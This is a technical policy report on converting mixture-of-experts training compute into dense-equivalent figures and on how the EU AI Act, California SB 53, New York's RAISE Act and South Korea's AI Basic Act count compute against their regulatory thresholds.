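The two studies also differ on how fast the advantage grows. For one expert in 32, each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by about 26% under the Ling team's law and by 9% under the joint law. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), suggests that the multiplier may stay about the same at every budget, because in its theory the number of active parameters determines how steeply loss falls, and extra experts mainly shift the curve by a constant amount.

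In an earlier study, Clark and colleagues (2022) concluded that the advantage of MoE models disappears beyond a certain model size. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to training every model on the same number of tokens, which left the MoE models undertrained. Their explanation is convincing, since both later scaling studies found that MoE models need more tokens. More recently, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) again found that loss falls as sparsity rises, at five budgets and with up to 98.1% sparsity. It is still unclear whether the advantage holds at 10^25 FLOP, because developers rarely train a dense model that large just for comparison.

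### The same size, compute and data

In most of these experiments, the MoE model has far more total parameters than the dense one. In *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?*, Li, Lo and colleagues (2025) instead compared MoE and dense models with equal total parameters and equal compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion.

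The MoE models did best when about 20% of their parameters were active, at both sizes. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, they did better than the dense model only when between 15% and 48% of their parameters were active. At 20%, the MoE model's error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a dense model trained with the same 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model trained with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two suggests that a dense model would need about 1.4 times as much training compute to match the MoE model.

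Because it had fewer active parameters, the MoE model could process 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with the same compute. To equalise the data as well, Li and colleagues trained the larger MoE models several times over on the dense model's 68 billion tokens. Repeating the data raised the loss only slightly, and it stayed below the dense model's. The effect on knowledge was greater. After further training on example answers, the MoE model trained on repeated data scored 24.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is about the score expected from guessing, while the one trained on fresh data scored 32.9%.

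Li and colleagues found a stable optimum at 20%, but Abnar and colleagues had found that the best level of sparsity rises with total model size. Li and colleagues argue that the models in the earlier study were trained on too little data. They used more compute per model and first searched for a good MoE design, so their result probably deserves more weight for models of the size they tested, though they trained none above 7 billion parameters.

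### Testing the two simple rules

One rule treats an MoE model as equal to a dense model with the same active-parameter compute. The other counts all its parameters. The experiments provide three tests:

| MoE model | Active-parameter compute (FLOP) | Compute of an equally good dense model (FLOP) | Total-parameter compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts, joint scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1.0 × 10^22 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
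| Ling-mini-beta, trained by Tian and colleagues | 5.1 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 2 billion parameters, 20% active, trained by Li and colleagues | 9.1 × 10^20 | about 1.3 × 10^21 | about 4.2 × 10^21 |

In all three cases, active-parameter compute understates the MoE model's dense-equivalent compute, by a factor of 1.4 to 7.2, and total-parameter compute overstates it, by a factor of 2.9 to 6.3. The geometric mean of the two counts is within a factor of 1.6 of the dense equivalent each time, but three small models are not enough to establish a general rule.

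The two fitted laws give a wide range for large models. For DeepSeek-V3, they put the dense equivalent between 1.4 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well above its active count of 3.3 × 10^24 and below its total count of 6.0 × 10^25. This is a long extrapolation, because DeepSeek-V3 used thousands of times as much compute as the runs behind the laws. The estimate is too uncertain to replace a count of operations, but it suggests that the active count alone greatly understates such a model's ability.

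The multipliers also don't count the time chips sit idle. Li and colleagues included dense models with roughly double the compute because MoE training usually has lower utilisation. If an MoE run needed twice as much chip time per operation, a multiplier of 3.4 in operations would fall to 1.7 in chip-hours.

### Equal loss and equal ability

All these conversions assume that two models with the same loss are equally capable. On most tasks that Abnar and colleagues tested, including language understanding and world knowledge, loss predicted the score regardless of sparsity. On reading comprehension, however, sparser models did worse at equal loss, perhaps because they do less arithmetic for each token they read. Writing out intermediate steps helped MoE models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters.

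Ling-mini-beta's scores were similarly uneven. It beat its dense counterpart on average, 45.5 to 44.0, but scored 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Sparse models are not necessarily weak at reasoning, though, because an MoE model trained by Li and colleagues slightly outscored a dense model with nearly twice the compute on the same benchmark.

Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer at the AI developer Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan adds that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A multiplier of 3.4 in pretraining therefore doesn't mean the finished model performs like one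 with 3.4 times the compute.

### What total parameters do govern

Total parameters are a poor guide to ability, but they determine how much memory a model needs. The MoE model in the worked conversion has about 265 billion total parameters and needs 530 GB to store them at 16 bits each. The dense model that matches it has 36 billion and needs 72 GB. The MoE model does a third as much arithmetic per token but needs more than seven times as much memory to hold its weights.

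Limited memory therefore changes which design is best. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to fit in the 80 GB of memory on one H100. The best number is 32 or more at a training budget of 10^21 FLOP, 16 at 10^22, and 8 at 10^23. At 10^24, a dense model is best. With eight H100s, 16 experts are still worthwhile at 10^24.

The cost of serving users depends on both the active and total parameter counts. When a chip processes a long prompt, arithmetic is the main constraint, so active parameters matter most. When it generates text quickly in small batches, memory reads are the limit, and because the tokens in a batch go to different experts, the chip may have to read most of the model's parameters.

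Epoch AI illustrates this with GPT-4, an MoE model that it assumes has 1.8 trillion total parameters. GPT-4 needs as much arithmetic as a dense model with 275 billion parameters and as many memory reads as one with 1.8 trillion. After accounting for communication between chips, Epoch AI estimates that generating short texts quickly with GPT-4 costs about as much as with a dense model of 950 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses an eighth of its experts costs as much to serve in this way as a dense model half its total size. This equivalent size measures cost and is different from the dense equivalent for loss.

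### Effective compute

Developers and forecasters often combine the number of operations with a multiplier for how well a training run uses them:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a reference method

The MoE run of 10^22 FLOP in the worked conversion has an effective compute of 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP relative to that study's dense models. The multiplier can also include gains from better data, better training algorithms and other improvements unrelated to experts. Forecasters use effective compute to track progress from larger training runs and better methods on one scale.

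Measuring progress by compute saved goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown (2020). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that training an image classifier to match AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012, when AlexNet was released. Hardware became about 11 times as efficient over a similar period at the pace of Moore's law, and the two gains multiply.

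NVIDIA's "effective" FLOP/s for the A100 is the chip's sparse peak, which the hardware design sets at twice the dense peak. Effective training compute, by contrast, compares two different calculations that reach the same loss or test score, and its multiplier is an estimate that changes with the compute budget and the reference method.

A figure for effective compute is only meaningful if the reference is stated. Under the Ling team's law, an MoE run of 10^22 FLOP would count as 7.2 × 10^22, twice the figure from the joint scaling law for the same number of operations. Two companies that each used their own dense models as the reference could not compare their totals.

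### How much efficiency improves each year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

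Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To separate the two, they estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b then rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of:

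e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The central estimate is sixfold, but the range is 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two LLaMA families give yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20 times, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. They also assume that methods improve efficiency equally at all scales, which doesn't fit the finding that the MoE advantage grows with budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year.

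The sixfold figure cannbe split into gains from MoE designs and gains from everything else. Epoch AI describes such gains broadly as "software efficiency", meaning the same capability from less training compute. The estimate of b covers better data, reasoning training and changes in architecture, and a developer that adopts an MoE design usually changes several of these at once. A switch from dense to MoE worth 3.4 to 7.2 times would equal about 8 to 13 months of progress at the sixfold rate, but that gain occurs once, and later improvements in MoE design add to it gradually.

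This also risks counting the same gain twice. If a forecaster multiplies an MoE model's active-parameter compute by a sparsity multiplier, and then by the yearly improvement since dense models were the norm, both factors include the benefit of the experts.

The choice between active and total parameters matters here too. If a database calculated an MoE model's compute from total parameters, and the result was 20 times the active figure, the equation would attribute about 0.5 units (0.168 × ln 20) of the model's unchanged capability to additional compute instead of better methods. This is equivalent to 1.7 years of the algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured.

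## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold and the Commission's counting rules

The European Union's AI Act counts the operations used to train a model, without adjusting for how efficiently the training run used them. The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, apply to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the counting rules in an annex. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

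### What the two thresholds trigger

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, so the Commission added one. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. The model's abilities can override this indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it was trained solely to transcribe speech, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still qualifies if it is broadly capable.

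A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider") has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Developers of open-source models above the threshold also lose an exemption from the documentation duties.

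The figure of 10^23 goes back to a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models of roughly that size and got between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, as the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records. The Commission raised the number because it decided that several of its earlier examples, which were research models from academic groups and non-profits, were unrepresentative.

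### What the Commission counts

Providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex gives examples on both sides:

| Use of compute | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | yes |
| Training other weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | yes |
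| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Evaluating the model or probing it for weaknesses | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no |
| Training the parent models used in distillation | no |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | no |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | no |

Generating synthetic training data can account for most of the compute a provider has to count. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If the model that generates the data is the same size as the model trained on it, each token kept takes 20 operations per active parameter to generate (two for each of the ten tokens generated per token kept) and 6 to train on. Generation is then about three quarters of the total.

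A provider could remove the compute used to generate synthetic data from its total by publishing the data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data, but as a result, two identical training runs can have different counts. The exclusion doesn't affect the 10^23 criterion, because only compute that directly updates the weights counts toward it.

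The rule on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, matters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because its pretraining took almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek could apparently leave out the compute used to train the specialist models that V4-Pro imitates, but would have to count the compute those models used to generate any private training text for it.

The Commission's rules count all operations equally, whatever their precision, whereas the US export metric weights them by bit length. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also recommend equal counting in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They argue that models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions differ only marginally in ability.

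Providers may use any estimation method if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If the estimate is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model's actual compute could therefore be on the other side of the threshold. The provider relies on its estimate, but if that is below 10^25, it must keep monitoring its compute use.

### Dense and sparse peaks in the hardware method

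One of the annex's two methods is the hardware formula, in which the chip's speed appears as its "peak theoretical performance". The Commission does not specify whether this peak is dense or sparse. Its examples suggest dense. Model H, a language model, took 370,000 hours on H100s, and the Commission assumes a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

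The annex gives 6.5 × 10^23. Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 hours on A100s. For these the Commission uses 300 TFLOP/s, close to the dense 16-bit peak of 312. With the sparse peaks from NVIDIA's data sheets, both counts double:

| Example | Peak in the annex (TFLOP/s) | Count (FLOP) | Sparse peak (TFLOP/s) | Count with sparse peak (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 300 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 624 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
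| Model H | 989 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 1,979 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

The error margin does not cover the difference. A provider that reported 1.3 × 10^24 for Model H would be stating that the true value lies between 9.2 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^24, and the dense count is well below that range. Model B's dense count is also below the range for its reported figure, which would start at 1.6 × 10^23.

Neither example is near 10^25 FLOP, but for a larger run, the choice of peak figure could determine whether the estimate exceeds the threshold. Four million H100-hours at 50% utilisation come to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP with the dense peak and 1.4 × 10^25 with the sparse one.

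A provider that measures its own utilisation can avoid the problem, because the peak cancels out if the provider uses the same figure to calculate both utilisation and compute. The error arises when someone combines a peak from a data sheet with a utilisation figure from elsewhere, as the Commission does in both examples. The annex also doesn't define "GPU utilisation". Some monitoring software uses the term for the share of time a chip is running any program, which can be far higher than the share of peak throughput it achieves.

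The assumed 50% utilisation keeps an estimate within the margin only if the true figure is between 35% and 65%, but Epoch AI's usual range for large runs starts at 30%. The estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Model H also casts doubt on the assumption. The model has a billion parameters, so that much compute would mean it trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the annex for which the Commission gives a token count. If it trained on 36 trillion, like Models C and E, its utilisation was about 16%. Perhaps the chip-hours also included work other than training passes.

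The Commission could settle which peak to use by specifying "without sparsity", as the US Commerce Department did in its 2024 proposal for reporting large clusters. This would work even for the rare model trained with 2:4 sparsity. For such a model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on non-zero weights and using the corresponding peak in the hardware formula. If they mean the sparse peak, the two methods give different totals, because that peak includes the skipped multiplications. They also advise adjusting utilisation to reflect actual use, which would remove the discrepancy, but using the dense peak is simpler.

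### A formula for dense models only

The annex's other method counts operations from the model's design. For "some dense" large language models, the Commission gives the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Data counts again each time it is repeated. Model G trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. The formula works well for dense models. Erben and colleagues compare it with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

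The annex has no formula for MoE models, although the largest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers now use this design. Its general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each full pass, forward and backward. For an MoE model, this implies counting only active parameters, as Erben and colleagues state explicitly. The Act's reference to computation "used" for training also suggests this reading.

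That makes the active reading almost certainly correct, but a provider who puts an MoE model's advertised size into the only parameter formula in the annex gets a very different result:

| Model | Active reading (FLOP) | Total reading (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 5.1 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^23 | below 10^23 if active, above if total |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^25 | below 10^25 if active, above if total |
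| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 | too close to call if active, above if total |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^26 | above 10^25 either way |

Like Beam, DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold when compute is counted by active parameters and above it when counted by total parameters. At Beam's ratio of total to active parameters, about 21, the two readings disagree for every run between 4.7 × 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, counted by active parameters. They also disagree at the lower criterion for Ling-mini-beta, Ant Group's research model. The preamble's phrase "at least a billion of parameters" doesn't settle which count to use, since this model has 17.5 billion parameters in total and 0.85 billion active.

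The formula's estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaves out the compute used for attention, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, so it is not a safe basis for not notifying the Commission.

A footnote in the annex adds a smaller problem. It is meant to limit the formula to models large enough for the computation in attention's comparisons between tokens to be negligible, so it requires a parameter count well above one twelfth of the context length. In the paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula, this condition applies to the model's width, not its parameter count. A model of width 8,192 would pass the original test only for contexts well under 98,000 tokens, whereas a billion-parameter model passes the Commission's version for any context well under 12 billion tokens. As written, the footnote excludes practically nothing, and a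 developer who trains on very long passages could rely on the formula even where it omits most of the computation.

The Commission and its outside experts disagree about how to count compute when developers build an MoE model out of models they have already trained. The Commission adds up the compute behind all the weights that go into the new model. The experts, Erben and colleagues, would by default count only the largest contributor, because they think that combining models mostly reuses existing abilities. An MoE model built from ten models trained separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule, but could stay well below 10^25 under theirs. They admit that their approach could let developers hide compute by combining many models of similar size, a problem the Commission's rule avoids.

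### What happens after a miscount

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since companies book chips long in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main pretraining run starts. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider calculated it. If the explanation is detailed enough, an official can see whether the provider used a sparse peak or total parameters.

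The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider. It cannot rely on safety measures, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

If a mistake makes a provider's compute count too high, it is better to correct the count than to submit a rebuttal. The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold when it judges a rebuttal, so an inflated figure also weakens the provider's case. If DeepSeek reported V4-Pro's compute using total parameters, the model would appear to be at 32 times the 10^25 threshold.

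The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This power matters particularly for MoE models, which can match dense models trained with several times as much compute. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of parameters, but do not specify whether to count total or active parameters. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months.

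An undercount matters even if the Commission can designate the model for its capabilities, because it affects when the duties begin. If the Commission designates a model, the duties start when it informs the provider. If the model had already passed 10^25 and the provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, and the Commission can fine the provider for not notifying it. A developer that relied on a favourable reading of the annex might therefore find that it had been in breach for months.

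### Disputes over the count

The Commission consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025. Its consultation paper, archived by the advocacy group Open Future (2025), listed the estimation of training compute among the concepts to clarify. Some responses discussed whether to count compute at all. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute as an imperfect measure for now because data volume is a worse guide to ability and developers must track compute anyway. It also calls for an alternative based on capabilities. The Commission kept compute as the main criterion but left open the option of using benchmarks later.

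The Commission's rule on synthetic data is stricter than the one Erben and colleagues favor. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable data, because a company that buys such data has no generation compute to report. They acknowledge, however, that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. That wording made it hard for the Commission to exclude it.

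The experts also wanted providers to report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4, which the 30% margin covers only if providers report the higher figure. The Commission lets providers choose one method, which saves them work but gives up a useful check. Comparing the estimates would immediately reveal the use of a sparse peak, which makes the hardware estimate twice the other, or of total parameters instead of active ones, which makes the parameter estimate 20 or 30 times too large.

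Erben and colleagues propose using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is closer to the lower one. If one estimate is correct and the other is twice as high, the harmonic mean is a third above the correct count. The true value is then 25% below the reported figure, so averaging would bring a sparse-peak error just inside the Commission's margin. Publishing only the average would also hide the error, which is a good reason to report the two estimates separately.

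### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

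The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties, so the compute count already affects what a company has to answer. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, but no dispute over a compute count has become public.

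Checking the counts will be difficult. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing declarations with cloud companies' records and looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. An efficient MoE model could also perform unusually well for its compute, so such a result would justify questions but would not prove that the count was false.

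Neither the 10^25 threshold nor the counting rules appear to have changed in 2026, although the EU amended other parts of the Act that year through a package called the AI omnibus. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can revise the guidelines whenever it sees a need.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that officials could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the officials' workload was very uncertain. A threshold of 10^26 would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly below it if the provider counted active parameters, but counting total parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, which is still above it.

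## Laws that start at 10^26 operations

California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds for regulating the largest AI models at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The number comes from President Biden's 2023 order, which asked developers to report on models trained with more operations than that. Neither American statute has a counting annex like the European Commission's, so developers have to work out which operations to include from a sentence or two of the law.

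### Three definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and leave employees free to report dangers. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and send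 the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only these large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, as well as smaller models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. The cost test resembled one in SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 priced the compute at average cloud rates, according to a California Assembly analysis.

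Numerical precision matters again under a cost test. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its dense peak. In BF16, 10^26 operations take 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million. In FP8, at the same utilisation, they cost $70 million, so the original act would not have covered the developer.

New York dropped the cost test before the law took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how the final version adopted California's definition of covered models. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's revenue test and its wording on operations and training stages. It is stricter in other ways, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and requiring large ones to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The governor signed the amendment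 on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 floating-point operations. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced AI technology and poses risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations can therefore fall outside the duties once it is no longer state of the art. Covered companies must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a process for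 handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

| | California | New York, as amended | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 | 10^26 or more |
| Training stages | original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes | same as California | cumulative training compute |
| Other conditions | revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | same revenue test; some link to New York State | most advanced technology; serious and widespread risk |
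| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Precision, sparsity, active parameters | not in the definition | not in the definition | not in the definition |

### What the wording leaves open

California and New York both refer to the computing power "used" in training, which points to the operations that the chips carried out. On that reading an MoE developer counts active parameters, a hardware estimate needs the dense peak, and an 8-bit operation weighs as much as a 32-bit one. This is very probably what a court would decide, but the developer has to infer it. Take an MoE model whose active parameters and tokens give 8 × 10^25 operations, and whose total parameters are 20 times the active ones:

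| Method | Result (FLOP) | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Six operations per active parameter per token | 8.0 × 10^25 | below |
| The same, with every activation recomputed | 1.1 × 10^26 | above |
| Hardware formula with the sparse peak by mistake | 1.6 × 10^26 | above |
| Six operations per total parameter per token | 1.6 × 10^27 | above |

The last two results are errors. The second result is harder to dismiss, because the chips do perform the recomputed operations. The Commission expressly excludes these operations, but the American statutes don't, so a developer near the threshold could change its legal status by buying more memory and recomputing less.

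Reinforcement learning leaves a larger gap. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer updates the weights based on how well the attempts did. Producing them can take most of the compute, and this plainly counts as the "computing for" reinforcement learning that the statutes include. But a developer could produce the same attempts beforehand, fine-tune on the good ones as ordinary data, and argue that only the fine-tuning counts. The EU prevents this for private data by counting the compute used to generate it.

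Distillation is another gap. New York's original act covered cheap models distilled from very large ones, but the amended act has no such clause. A developer could train one model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled version that took 5 × 10^25. The distilled model would probably not count as a frontier model, but the larger one would still make the company a frontier developer.

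Operations are added up across successive releases. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model, 10^25 on its first release and a further 2.5 × 10^25 on turning that into a second, the second release has a total of 1.05 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, though no single stage reached the threshold. The total appears to include only the company's own computing, however. A frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, and a start-up that fine-tunes another company's 10^26-operation model has not used that much itself.

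Official guidance could settle these points. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill quotes a statement that the Attorney General would be able to adjust its scope, but in the final version the department can only advise the Legislature. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards, but changing the 10^26 threshold would still take a new statute. New York's act gives its regulator rulemaking authority, and the Korean act leaves the detailed requirements to the science ministry, so a counting rule would be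 easier to adopt in either place than in California.

### The rescinded control on model weights

For a few months, the US government had a 10^26 threshold that came with a definition of operations. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to count the mathematical operations used in pretraining and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate training data.

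That instruction partly answered a question the state laws leave open. Filtering a web crawl with another model was clearly curation, but it was less clear whether writing synthetic text counted as "collection". If generation makes up about three quarters of the total, as it can under the EU's rules, including it raises a run of 4 × 10^25 operations to 1.7 × 10^26.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Since its rescission, no federal export rule has applied a training-compute threshold to model weights.

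### GPT-4 under both counts

A developer knows its own parameter and token counts, but outsiders have to rely on leaks and indirect evidence to tell whether a closed model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI has never confirmed the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The usual figures come from the SemiAnalysis article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). It reported 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two experts used for each token, and about 55 billion shared parameters. It also reported that the model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats.

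active: 6 × (55 + 2 × 111) × 10^9 × 13 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

total: 6 × (55 + 16 × 111) × 10^9 × 13 × 10^12 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

GPT-4 is thus well below 10^26 on one count and above it on the other. The reported hardware settles which is right. Patel and Wong give about 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days, and a utilisation of 32% to 36%. With the middle values:

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

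To reach 1.4 × 10^26 in that time, the chips would have had to run at more than twice their dense peak and slightly above their sparse peak. The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but both use numbers from the same article and could share an error. GPT-4 would still be below 10^26 if the estimate were too low by a factor of three, but might not be if it were too low by a factor of ten.

### Anthropic's disclosure

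Estimates for newer models are based on much less information. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates have typically been too high.

One of the people who had guessed too high explained how. The discussion began when backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it comparable with the state laws' count. In a reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revisited an earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 series. It had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. Nesov now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter more likely:

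before: 6 × 120 × (650 × 10^9)² ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

after: 6 × 60 × (450 × 10^9)² ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

An error in the number of parameters has a squared effect on the compute estimate, because a bigger model also gets more data. Nesov's size estimate depended on what Anthropic earns from serving the model and on how fully its chips are used, and lowering the assumed use from over 60% to about 40% lowered the size estimate. The old estimate also assumed FP8 precision on hardware equivalent to 50,000 H100s, while the new one assumes BF16 on half as many. Halving both the chips and the operations per chip accounts for the same factor of four. The revised numbers are still guesses, fitted to one statement that gives an upper limit but does not specify the precision.

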